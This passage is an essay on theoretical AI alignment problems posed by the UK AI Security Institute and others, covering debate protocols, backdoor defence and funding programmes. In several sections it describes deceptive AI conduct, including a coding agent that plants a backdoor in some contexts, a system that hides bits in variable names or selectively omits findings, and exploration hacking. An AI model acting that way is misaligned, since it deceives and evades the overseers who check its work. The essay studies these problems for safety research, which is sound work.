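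Under the protocol, Alice can lose with a true claim if her argument for it is fragile. Wei Dai, a commenter, gave an extreme example in which a halting oracle replaces the judges and the debate is about one program, T. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to T, so Bob can change the oracle's answers on all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that on some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time would give more accurate answers, which would provide some idea of ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. He admitted that this second method sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

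Choosing μ is also difficult. People may be right about 99 percent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask almost only questions from the remaining 1 percent. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. Even if μ is known, Bob's set of questions is far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of Bob at the start, ask it about each question separately, and test it on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy would need to have planned for the whole debate in advance, which Irving did not know how to avoid.

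The complexity list condenses all this into one subproblem, which is to find a version of prover-estimator debate in which the estimator can prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias. Irving's post provides a starting assumption, but a theorist would still have to choose μ and limit both debaters' computing power.

### Finding the situation in which a model would misbehave

*Eliciting bad contexts*, by Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak, described another problem in January 2025, before UK AISI wrote the sketch. An AI agent behaves well in some context A, but in some sense knows of a related context B in which it would behave badly. The task is to find B, given A. For example, a coding agent might write sound code for a payment system, but would have inserted a backdoor if the request had mentioned that the security team was on holiday. The method would have to start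 from the actual request and produce the one that mentions the holiday.

A debater that avoids a winning counterargument fits the same description. A debate in which someone makes that counterargument is a bad context for the debater that currently wins, so a method for finding bad contexts would also find exploration hacking. If the method is resource-intensive, developers could run it occasionally and use the results to train a classifier that uses fewer resources.

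The problem is easier in one respect than ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because anyone who has found a candidate for B can run the model on it and see what it does, whereas ARC has no such test for an honest reporter. Finding the candidate probably requires looking inside the model. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that their problem is arguably a more concrete restatement of inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained model pursues the goal it was trained for.

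Commenters pointed out that, with enough searching, one can find a jailbreak that makes even a well-behaved model say almost anything, so a bad context always exists. Someone agreed and suggested looking only for contexts that a model might reach without an attacker, but nobody in the discussion had a definition of these. Someone else proposed searching only among plausible inputs. *ContextBench*, a benchmark published in 2026, measures something similar by scoring methods on how strongly the text they produce triggers a behaviour and how fluently it reads. Existing methods struggled to do well on both.

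AISI asks complexity theorists whether there is a version of its model, in which a small circuit calls poorly understood components, where finding bad contexts is possible "in a nontrivial way". The theorist has to decide what counts as nontrivial.

### Why honesty, and why guarantees in the limit

The team began with honesty because it thought many of the ways a misaligned system could do large-scale harm involve deception. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed action would be harmful, and use it for other alignment research without fear of sabotage. The agenda adds that honesty is fairly easy to define and sometimes possible to check. Several research programmes were already aiming at something like honesty, including debate, ARC's work and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI.

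The team chose to aim for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process meets a specification given enough good human data, training time and model capacity. It saw these as a middle ground between tests on current models, which it considered weak evidence about much more capable ones, and a full formal proof about a real system, which it considered probably out of reach. Because an asymptotic guarantee only describes the limit, the safety case also needs evidence that actual training gets close to that limit. In May 2025 the team had neither the guarantee nor this evidence for debate. Obfuscated arguments were a theoretical reason to expect that debate would not converge to honesty, and the planned remedy, prover-estimator debate, was still unpublished.

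UK AISI claimed that the number of theorists working on alignment could grow by an order of magnitude on existing problems alone. It reasoned that most problems don't depend on one another, and that a specialist can understand one without learning the whole safety case. The agenda gives no count of theorists or problems to support the figure. It lists seven theoretical problems, some of which cover many smaller ones, and mentions two of ARC's conjectures. UK AISI also warned that many entries were not yet concrete enough to work on.

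### The Alignment Project's list

Less than three months later, UK AISI published a much longer list with the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI alignment and control. The list has eleven research areas, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. In UK AISI's index, the first six are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning. The Alignment Project advises readers to go directly to their own field, so a complexity theorist can work on the questions without knowing that they began as gaps in a safety case.

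The entries follow the same format, from a summary to suggested reading. The complexity page has nine groups with 34 numbered subproblems in total. Ten of these concern improvements to debate. The other groups cover independence of evidence, prover-verifier games, small circuits that call poorly understood components, honesty as distinct from correctness, unexploitable search, backdoors, heuristic arguments, and "moonshots". Prover-verifier games adapt interactive proofs into a training scheme in which the verifier learns to solve tasks by questioning the prover. The moonshots entry is for entirely different approaches to building safe systems and has no subproblems.

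### When several pieces of evidence count as one

An AI system that argues for a claim will often offer many imperfect pieces of evidence. Suppose a supervisor thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the system presents ten findings, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the findings are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. If all ten come from the same dataset, they may be worth no more than one finding, which would raise the odds only to 2 to 1. A system that presents ten versions of one finding could make a supervisor who treats them as independent almost certain of a doubtful claim.

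Telling whether pieces of evidence are independent is a general problem of reasoning, but debate depends on solving it. The proofs for prover-estimator debate need a condition called s-supportedness, which roughly means that claims have several independent pieces of evidence behind them, so that one mistake does not overturn the result. AISI asks how to tell in practice whether evidence is independent, which topics satisfy the condition, and whether a different notion of independence would be enough for the proofs. It expects the right notion to differ between, for example, large experimental databases and philosophical argument. It also asks whether overseers could use debate itself to judge whether evidence is independent, which would be circular if the second debate needed the same condition.

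The human side has the same weakness, since different judges tend to share biases. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Pfau and Irving, argued that AI systems with the same weights, data and training may produce more correlated work than people do. Even without intending sabotage, such systems could produce a large body of research that leads to an overconfident safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues added that debate and similar protocols may fail here because these protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. So in 2026 some of the researchers who had helped pose the problem still regarded it as open.

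### Choices that nobody checks

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving describe how honest answers can still do harm when a system has many to choose from. If researchers ask which experiments to run next, many replies will be sound, and a deceptive system could always pick one that leaves out whatever the researchers have overlooked. It could also use its choices to send hidden messages. If there are 16 equally good ways to name the variables in a program, each program can carry four bits, and a thousand programs can carry 500 bytes.

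The system has to score nearly as well as possible on a known reward, and the designers want to prevent it from also optimising a secret reward or transmitting hidden information. One remedy is to make it choose at random among the good answers. If randomness is rewarded directly, however, the system can randomise variable names and still choose the parts that matter. A cryptographic alternative is to accept only answers whose hash is all zeros, so that each additional bit of hash halves the number of acceptable answers and reduces the system's freedom to choose. But finding an answer that meets a 20-bit condition takes about a million attempts, and a long program may leave thousands of bits free.

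Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who has not seen the rule, gives her answer.
3. If the rule does not label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins, provided he can produce an answer that scores about as well and is not evil under his rule.

Suppose there are eight equally good answers. Bob's best rule labels all but one of them evil. If Alice always gives the same answer, he spares a different one and wins every time. If she chooses at random, she wins one time in eight whichever answer he spares, and no strategy guarantees her more. Pfau and Irving also assume that near every harmful answer there is a harmless one that scores about as well, and conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be harmless. That conclusion requires a different harmless answer for each harmful one. If a hundred programs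 with hidden flaws are all variants of one sound program, the assumption can hold, but choosing at random will mostly produce flawed programs.

One commenter thought the approach could not be rescued, because half the time is far too often and because Bob could also label harmless answers evil, pushing a well-behaved Alice into harmful ones. One of the two replied that most rules available to Bob have nothing to do with harm, so a well-behaved Alice would mainly have to vary harmless features, and that a scheming Alice would struggle to pursue the same hidden aim from one request to the next. But he doubted that the game could make harmful answers rare overall in cases such as code with security holes. The commenter preferred to penalise a system for departing from how a person would continue the work. The reply was that this would hold the system near human ability and require many people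 during training.

In its list of complexity problems, AISI asks how to restrict the choices that matter, or how to prove that a system does not use its freedom to choose. Hashing the wording of an answer is not enough, because a system can rephrase the answer until it finds a suitable hash.

### Honest but wrong

Buhl and colleagues define honesty in their sketch as giving correct answers, though they knew that honesty and correctness differ. A doctor who reports the most likely diagnosis is honest even if it turns out to be wrong. In training, the difference matters when debate cannot reach a correct answer. AISI notes that the existing theorems guarantee nothing in such cases, and that the debate could output anything. (Buhl and colleagues were more hopeful about questions without stable answers, on which they expected the protocol to return no answer.) If theorists could define honesty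 as a weaker property, debate might at least return the system's best guess, perhaps with less computation and under weaker stability conditions.

AISI offers what it calls an initial guess at a definition. Some runs of the expensive procedure M end in a correct answer and others in an incorrect one. The answers count as honest if no small circuit of a certain type can tell the two sorts of run apart much better than chance. If a small circuit could spot the error, a capable system could have spotted it too, so a wrong answer looks like a lie; otherwise it looks like an honest mistake. AISI also asks what other definitions would be useful, so a theorist who takes up the problem has to choose a definition as well as meet it.

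### The objection that the list leans on debate

Half of the 34 subproblems on the complexity page are in the groups on debate, independence of evidence and honesty, which all refer to the theorems on prover-estimator debate. When the agenda came out in May, one commenter wrote that he didn't expect debate to work but was glad it had led to subproblems of wider use. The list would be different if it started from the question of how to make learning from human feedback or model-based reinforcement learning work. The commenter also thought that some notions, such as systematic human error, become as large as the alignment problem itself when modelled in detail, so theorists would have to study how AI systems could learn them safely instead of formalising them first and applying them afterwards.

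Irving agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. He responded on human error by pointing to the assumption about an unknown fraction of questions, which avoids modelling people in detail. The Alignment Project's introduction also acknowledges the imbalance. It says the most detailed areas are those its teams and collaborators had worked on, not necessarily the most important ones. It promises more on the other areas in later versions and invites proposals on problems the list leaves out. Unexploitable search and bad contexts would still matter if debate failed, but the stability questions would lose most of their purpose.

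Safety engineers have a different complaint. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on alignment safety cases has moved away from practice in the industries it borrowed the term from, such as those that build safety-critical systems. In those industries, a safety case is a tool for finding and reducing hazards throughout a system's life, while the alignment versions mostly justify a finished system. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it to direct research, before any such system existed. But they name three dangers and work through only one, false research papers, leaving out malicious code and the system's escape from the datacentre.

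Anthropic's alignment team compiled its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, by asking members to describe problems they thought important and sorting the answers into categories. The list, which the team called a "tasting menu", is meant for AI researchers looking for work they can start at once, and most entries call for experiments. Both lists include the problem of overseers who make systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit. Anthropic suggests building test cases in which the experimenters know the true reward, giving the model a flawed version of it, and looking for ways to recover a better one. Irving instead assumes a limit on how often people err and asks what a protocol can guarantee no matter which errors they make. Anthropic also hopes to identify honesty from a model's internal representations of what is true, whereas AISI asks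 for a definition of honesty.

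## How well posed the 2025 problems were

Learning theorists regularly pose open problems to one another at conferences, and the organisers publish what they expect. The *Call for Open Problems* (2026) from the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) gives authors four pages, in which they must state the problem clearly, explain why it matters, describe partial results or known barriers, and make it all intelligible to theorists in general. It also tells them to ask whether a paper that solved the problem would be a clear accept. A joint call by COLT and ICML (2012), a machine learning conference, asked for problems that are "important, interesting, and not too easy". A notice for that call, Communications of the ACM's *COLT/ICML Open Problems and ICML Instructions*, said that writing a precise formulation often helps authors understand their own problem.

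Such calls assume a mathematical setting, which alignment often lacks. Scott Aaronson argued in *Reform AI Alignment* (2023) that a science needs data or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers need an outside check that can show when they are wrong. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, spent two years on alignment at OpenAI. In October 2025 he told a UK AISI workshop that progress since then had been almost entirely empirical, and that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do. In the written version of that talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he asks alignment researchers to send problems to his group in Texas, which he wants to run as a kind of theory consulting shop.

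This advice, together with ARC's account of how it worded its no-coincidence conjecture, suggests five tests for an alignment problem:

1. The statement fixes a model, so readers agree on what the objects are and what each player knows and can do.
2. Somebody could in principle prove or refute it.
3. Partial results count, such as a special case or a weaker bound.
4. Known theorems bear on it, so a specialist has somewhere to start.
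5. Either answer matters for alignment.

A question that Eric Neyman of ARC gave Aaronson passes all five. Training turns a long string x (the data and random choices) into a much shorter string f(x) (the trained model). Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from the model alone. Neyman asks whether an efficient algorithm can always condense x into a digest, about as short as the model, from which those properties are still easy to compute. If so, people who want to explain a model need only this digest of its training, but otherwise they may need the whole record.

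Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let f(x) = bˣ mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who knows x can also compute cˣ mod N for another base c. The number x mod (p − 1)(q − 1) is a perfect digest. For N = 15 and x = 1,000,003, the digest is 3, and 7³ and 7ˣ both equal 13 mod 15. But nobody knows how to compute this digest for a large N without factoring N. Aaronson has not proved that every other digest fails, so the question is still open.

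Settling on a suitable model can be a research result in itself. ARC stated its conjecture for reversible circuits because random neural networks are awkward to reason about, and many of them give nearly the same output for every input. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out which random networks avoid this. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs on different inputs quickly become uncorrelated exactly when the activation function averages zero over a normal distribution. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails because it averages about 0.4, but subtracting that average fixes the problem. (The essay gives the average as 1/√π, but it is 1/√(2π).) Aaronson says the result only makes it possible to state the conjecture properly for neural networks. He doubts that the conjecture is true, but he likes that the question has an answer.

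### Six entries on the complexity list

The complexity page by AISI has entries at every level of precision.

| Entry | Fixed model | Provable or refutable | Partial results count | Known theorems bear on it | Either answer matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a factor from the bound on the estimator, or prove the bound tight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find a natural class of functions that is defendable but not learnable | Yes | Except for "natural" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
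| Find the right definition of stability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find a useful definition of honesty | Partly | No | Yes | A few | Yes |
| Tell in practice whether evidence is independent | No | No | Unclear | A few | Yes |
| Find good protocols for training a prover | No | No | Unclear | A few | Only a "yes" |

The bound concerns how much computation the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs compared with the prover. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revised in July 2026, put it on the order of

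q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

Here q is the number of subclaims in each round, d the number of rounds, n the length of the question, and η the extra reward that a dishonest prover may still collect. A theorist can work on any of these factors separately. The exponential factor arises because the estimator writes down a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

The requirement that arguments be stable affects the bound through η. A parameter ρ measures how fragile an argument is: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), so η has to be smaller than that, and dividing by η² adds a factor of more than ρ^(2d+2). An argument written out in full has up to q^d steps, so as the bound stands, the protocol saves work on long arguments only if q is larger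 than ρ². When two thirds of the evidence supports a claim, ρ is about 4, so each round needs more than 16 subclaims, and at 17 the exponential factor exceeds 2 × 10^15. Proving that this factor can be removed would make the protocol far more practical, while proving that it can't would show that some provers force the estimator to do that much work.

The only undefined term in the backdoor entry is "natural". UK AISI's May 2025 agenda had pointed to a conjecture in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that one-way functions exist and requires only that the functions in the class can be evaluated in polynomial time. The August list requires a natural class instead, which makes a solution harder to judge but more valuable.

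Christiano and colleagues already had an example that separates defending from learning, but it is unnatural and little about trained networks follows from it. It uses a model where every algorithm can consult an enormous table of random bits. The class consists of 2ⁿ functions that read their values from separate parts of the table. Any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find a second function that differs from the original only rarely, and the defender has nothing to detect. A learner fails because it can't predict random bits. A second version allows every function one hard-coded exception, which gives the attacker room to plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

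Christiano and colleagues also pose a question that avoids the troublesome word. They ask whether an efficient defender exists for polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, which have no efficient learner under a standard cryptographic assumption. AISI could have put that question on its page instead of the general one.

For stability, the protocol is settled, but the condition to put into the theorem is not. AISI asked whether its definition was the right one, and it was not. The proof contained an error, which a corrected definition has since fixed. In the earlier example of 99 papers, the corrected ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, when 66 papers support the claim, because overturning a random 17 of them changes the majority. When only 50 support it, overturning any one is enough, so ρ is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this quantity matches fractional block sensitivity, which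 theorists have studied for Boolean functions, so a newcomer can borrow existing results. However, "right" still needs a definition. It could mean the weakest condition under which the theorem holds, which a theorist could prove, or the condition that most real arguments meet, which only experiments could show.

AISI's first guess at a definition of honesty is that no small circuit can tell correct runs from incorrect ones much better than chance. This doesn't specify how small the circuit must be or which questions the runs come from. It also seems to count a system as honest when every run ends in a wrong answer, since there are then no correct runs to tell apart from the incorrect ones. But AISI wants a definition that makes debate work under weaker conditions or with less computation, so a useful test of any proposed definition is whether it supports such a theorem.

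The problem of finding "good protocols for training a prover" comes with no way to check whether a protocol is good. "Good" could mean that the protocol makes the verifier accurate, teaches the prover to explain itself clearly, or takes little compute to run, so someone who looks for a good protocol and fails has no result to report. The moonshots entry has no subproblems and is in effect an invitation to propose a research programme.

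### Sharpening one entry

The entry on independent evidence can become a problem that passes the first four tests. Suppose an AI agent presents 100 findings and claims that each has a different source. An expert can trace any finding to its source, but tracing takes time. How many findings must the expert trace to always accept an honest agent and to catch, with 99 percent probability, an agent whose findings come from at most 50 sources?

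The expert needs to check 27 findings to have at least a 99 percent chance of catching a false claim. The expert picks findings at random and rejects the claim if two of them share a source. The hardest case is when each of 50 sources supplies exactly two of the 100 findings. A random 27 findings then include a pair from the same source 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 98.8 percent for 26. No cleverer way of choosing findings helps, because the agent can scatter the pairs at random. As in the birthday problem, the number needed grows with the square root of the total, so about 300 are enough for 10,000 findings from 5,000 sources.

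This version keeps one useful idea, making the agent commit to a claim about its sources before anyone checks, but it loses most of the original difficulty. It assumes that the expert can always say where a finding came from, and that two findings either share a source or are unrelated. Ten experiments on ten datasets may have no source in common and still rely on the same questionable assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* separates crisp research tasks, whose success people can verify, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues put combining correlated evidence among the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Tracing sources is a crisp task, and an expert who could trace every shared assumption as well would already have solved the fuzzy one.

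A theorist could move back toward the original by letting the expert make mistakes or letting sources partly overlap. Either change requires a further decision about how findings depend on each other, and the entry gives no guidance on how to make it.

### What AISI and a reader thought of the list

UK AISI said in May 2025 that many of its problems were "not concrete enough to work on yet", and promised to update them. Some had improved by August. The questions about prover-estimator debate now referred to a published theorem, honesty had a candidate definition, and the entry on unexploitable search had gained specific subproblems. The request for theorems for turning unstable arguments in ordinary language into stable ones had hardly changed.

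A commenter on the May agenda sorted its problems into theorems about specific debate ideas and fuzzy notions that need formalising. Irving found the division reasonable. It fits the August complexity list too, though the two groups are very unequal in size. On a strict reading, about five of the 34 subproblems contain something that a theorist could prove or refute as it stands, even if one forgives the word "natural":

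- whether a factor in the estimator's bound can go
- whether the prover can manage with less accurate probabilities
- whether the estimator really needs the exponential-time algorithm in the proof
- whether some natural class is defendable but not learnable
- whether the no-coincidence conjecture is true

Three of these concern a single protocol, so the most precise part of the list is also the part that depends most on debate.

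### Solving or defining

Irving argued for precise problem statements in a keynote to the same October gathering, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He said that well-posed problems motivate researchers, and that the field may be held back because experts don't know which problems are important and fit their tools. He wants people to write problems down in the language of each discipline and to say what each formalisation captures and misses. A model can be wrong in most respects, like a physicist's spherical cow, and still isolate something worth proving.

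The main reason for doubt is in Aaronson's essay. Theorems such as IP = PSPACE need an exact statement to check. For alignment, that statement would have to express that an AI system will be nice and do what its users want, and Aaronson suspects that writing it down is about 90 percent of the problem. One could conclude that people who know what the definitions are for should write them, because an outside specialist asked to "find a good notion of independence" will be tempted to pick one with a neat answer. Aaronson doesn't go that far. He asks for problems and poses a definitional one himself, which is how to formalise a backdoor, perhaps a hidden shutdown command, that a model can remove only by damaging its own abilities.

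The definition of defendability shows how much such work can depend on one detail. In the backdoor game, the attacker has to choose the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose instead that he could choose it afterwards, and that every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. He could pick the function that outputs 1 at the trigger as the original, and a function that outputs 1 at some other random input as the backdoored version. In both cases the defender would see a function and an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored. Christiano and colleagues noticed that this attacker removes a backdoor instead of planting one, and they fixed the order of moves to rule out the attack. Without that rule, their theorem linking defence to the VC dimension would be false. Someone who knew only the game's formal rules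 would have had no reason to see the attack as a flaw in the definition.

Still, precise statements have drawn in people who improved the definitions. A conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) led Aaronson and Dunbar to work out where it makes sense for neural networks, and theorists who joined later found the mistake in the definition of stability because they had a theorem to check it against. ARC says it formalised its belief partly because nobody could settle an argument about the informal version. It also published its discarded drafts and explained what was wrong with them, which gives outsiders much of the context that a definition alone leaves out.

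So outsiders can reasonably take on a missing definition when it is meant for use in a particular theorem, as stability and honesty are in debate, because they can check for themselves whether a candidate works. If they worked on independence in practice, or on a good way to train a prover, they would depend on AISI's opinion of the result, much as entrants to ARC's 2022 contest depended on ARC's.

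The rewards also favour solving problems over defining them. A paper that tightens a known bound easily fits COLT's standard, while one that proposes a definition has to persuade referees that it matters before anyone has used it. COLT's *Call for Open Problems* (2017) welcomed problems that nobody had studied theoretically, if the author gave a convincing reason, and suggested offering money for a solution. But a prize for a definition needs a judge who can tell when someone has found it. Irving's talk describes sharpening the main open questions as "high-leverage work" in its own right, which suggests that funders should pay for it as research rather than expect it as a by-product of solving problems.

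## 2023 to 2026: grants, prizes and workshops, and who took part

Theorists need paid time to work on these problems. Since 2022, companies, charities and governments have offered jobs, prizes, grants and workshops to bring in people from outside the field.

### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI and in Texas

In June 2022 Aaronson announced that he would take a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, and he stayed for two years. His best-known project was a hidden watermark for text written by a language model, which he explained in a public lecture in Austin in November 2022.

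A language model gives each possible next word a probability p and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few words determine a random-looking number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the word with the largest r^(1/p). Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell this from an ordinary random pick. Someone with the key can recompute r for each word in a text and add up the values of −ln(1 − r). The total for 100 words is about 100, give or take 10, if a person wrote them, and about 150 if a model using the scheme chose each one from two equally likely candidates.

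Watermarking suited a theorist because it had a clear goal, which was to let the key holder detect the text without readers noticing anything. But a watermark only shows where a text came from, not whether a system does what its users intend, and thorough paraphrasing removes it. OpenAI had not added watermarking to ChatGPT when Aaronson left in 2024.

In spring 2025 he announced a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, to hire students and postdocs in Austin to work on theoretical computer science motivated by alignment. He wants to run this group as a consulting shop. He had already spent two paid years at OpenAI without finding a systematic answer to what theorists could do, so a lack of time and money was not the only obstacle.

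### Prizes for theory

ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, offered at least $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. The prize also carried the possibility of a research job at ALTER. The organisers had to decide what was substantial, much as ARC had judged the entries to its 2022 contest. The agenda has its own mathematics, including infra-Bayesianism, so newcomers had to study for a long time before attempting anything, and they earned nothing unless their entry won.

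Superlinear, a website for prize competitions, hosted that prize and an "Econ Theory AI Alignment Prize" for work using theoretical economics. One essay that won an award, *On the correspondence between AI-misalignment and cognitive dissonance*, uses a model from behavioural economics to compare misalignment with the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs.

A third competition, the AI Alignment Awards, was for work on the shutdown problem and on systems that learn the wrong goal from their training. Elliott Thornley entered an early version of his proposal for agents with incomplete preferences. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reproduces parts of the entries with the judges' comments. One entrant argued that each value a system learns depends on the values it already has, so nobody can predict the result without following the whole process. The entrant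 supplied a mathematical framework for this and said an improved version might provide a full predictive theory. John Wentworth, a judge, praised the submission as unusually strong. Like ARC's contest, this one rewarded promising work in progress.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

On 14 December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, announced $10 million in grants. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

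Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, later reported that it had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications, for a total of $9.9 million. The median grant was $150,000, and half of the recipients were graduate students. About half of the projects dealt with weak-to-strong generalisation, the team's own research topic, and most of the others were also experimental, so the programme did little for theory. It did show that large grants with a short application form can attract thousands of applicants.

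Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team. Grant recipients kept their money, but the people who had chosen the projects no longer worked together.

### Workshops in Berkeley and London

Many complexity theorists spend a week or a semester at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The institute held the workshops "Alignment, Trust, Watermarking, and Copyright Issues in LLMs" in October 2024 and "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs" in April 2025, where its usual participants could attend talks on alignment without deciding to change fields. Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on backdoors was discussed earlier, leads research on resilience at the institute and advises AISI's grant programme.

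On 8 August 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) invited users of the proof language Lean to an event in London planned for 29 to 31 October. Attendance was by invitation, with some travel support. Irving wrote that a central aim was to get more specialists in complexity theory, learning dynamics, other areas of theory and software verification working on safety, including people who had never done so.

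Irving saw two uses for verification experts. They could harden the software that safety work depends on, and they could turn safety theorems into machine-checked proofs, as someone had already done for the 2023 debate theorem. The one reader who replied in the public thread asked, "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with links to AISI's list of problems, which could help a specialist decide whether to come.

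Aaronson and Irving both spoke there, but they were already working on alignment, so their published talks don't show whether anyone new joined.

### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. It is the largest attempt so far to pay people to work on a list of this kind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the sum at $20 million, and Open Philanthropy's funding for technical alignment and oversight projects the year before at about $12 million. The backers at launch included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

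The UK government offered grants of about £50,000 to £1 million, along with up to £5 million in AWS computing credits. Investors could also put venture capital into commercial ideas. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, and people "just beginning to explore" the research areas were as welcome as those who knew them well.

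The application had two stages:

1. Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest. They chose one area from AISI's list and had 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, 500 for the planned results and 200 for the budget. They could also list five earlier publications relevant to the proposal, so a complexity theorist could qualify with papers on complexity.
2. Shortlisted applicants worked with a "research sponsor" for four weeks to turn the idea into a full proposal. A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed it, and each funder could also score it by its own criteria.

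Working for four weeks with a sponsor who knows why a problem matters can keep a specialist from choosing a neat definition that misses the problem's purpose. AISI also offers successful applicants an expert to consult throughout the project. The value of this help depends on who works at AISI, and the researchers who wrote the list moved to a new organisation in 2026.

Some of the criteria fit theory badly. AISI looked for clearly defined objectives and expected outcomes, tangible outputs, and originality "beyond incremental improvements". A proposal to remove one factor from the estimator's bound in prover-estimator debate has a clear objective, but a reviewer could call it incremental. Defining honesty is a more ambitious goal, but a researcher who proposes it cannot say what the result will look like or when it will arrive.

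AISI also pays monthly in arrears, and only after recipients report on their milestones. A theorist trying to prove a bound can plan milestones, such as first handling debates with one round, then debates with few subclaims per round, but this is harder when the goal is a definition.

### From 800 applications to 60 projects

AISI announced the results on 20 February 2026. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (UK AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The funded projects were spread across eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

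About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and six in ten shortlisted proposals won a grant. Reviewers therefore rejected far more applicants on the short statement than on the full proposal. The timetable, set before anyone knew how many people would apply, allowed one week for the first stage. If all 800 applicants had used their full 1,200 words, reviewers would have had nearly a million words to read in that week.

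New partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives its contribution as $7.5 million and says the money supports ideas that people can pursue outside the big AI companies. Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute joined at the same time. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all contribute, so companies that build AI systems are helping to pay for research on whether those systems are safe. Each funder has the right to score proposals, which makes the independent panel more important, though no funder is known to have used its scores to protect its own interests.

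An even split of the £27 million would give each project £450,000, but the actual grants vary widely. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR reports support of up to $165,000 a year for each of four Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Two of these grants went to the statisticians Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they work.

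In February the government expected a second round to open that summer, and in March *Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), still gave the same date. By 13 August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. It also described the £27 million as already awarded in the first round. In February that had been the total available, so a second round would presumably have needed new money.

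The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still expects to run other academic grant programmes. Its Challenge Fund, a smaller programme, opened in March 2025. According to AISI's *Grants*, the fund pays at most £200,000 per project and typically allows two weeks of work with a sponsor. A theorist who missed the first round can't yet count on an equivalent offer.

### How many of the projects are theoretical

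Six of the 60 projects have a public description clear enough to classify. AISI's announcement describes three, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen describes one (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

In the count below, a project is theoretical if its main product is a mathematical model or a proof, and empirical if its main product is a working system or an experiment. The last column shows whether at least one leader had published on AI alignment or safety before the fund opened. Leaders marked "Mainly other fields" are known for other work but may have an earlier paper on the subject.

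| Leaders | Project | Type | Earlier alignment or safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero | "Scientist AI", a system that checks its own hypotheses | Empirical | Yes |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economic rules and information for AI systems | Theoretical | Mainly other fields |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A more predictable training method | Both | Mainly other fields |
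| Benjamin Van Roy | A mathematical model of misalignment | Theoretical | Yes |
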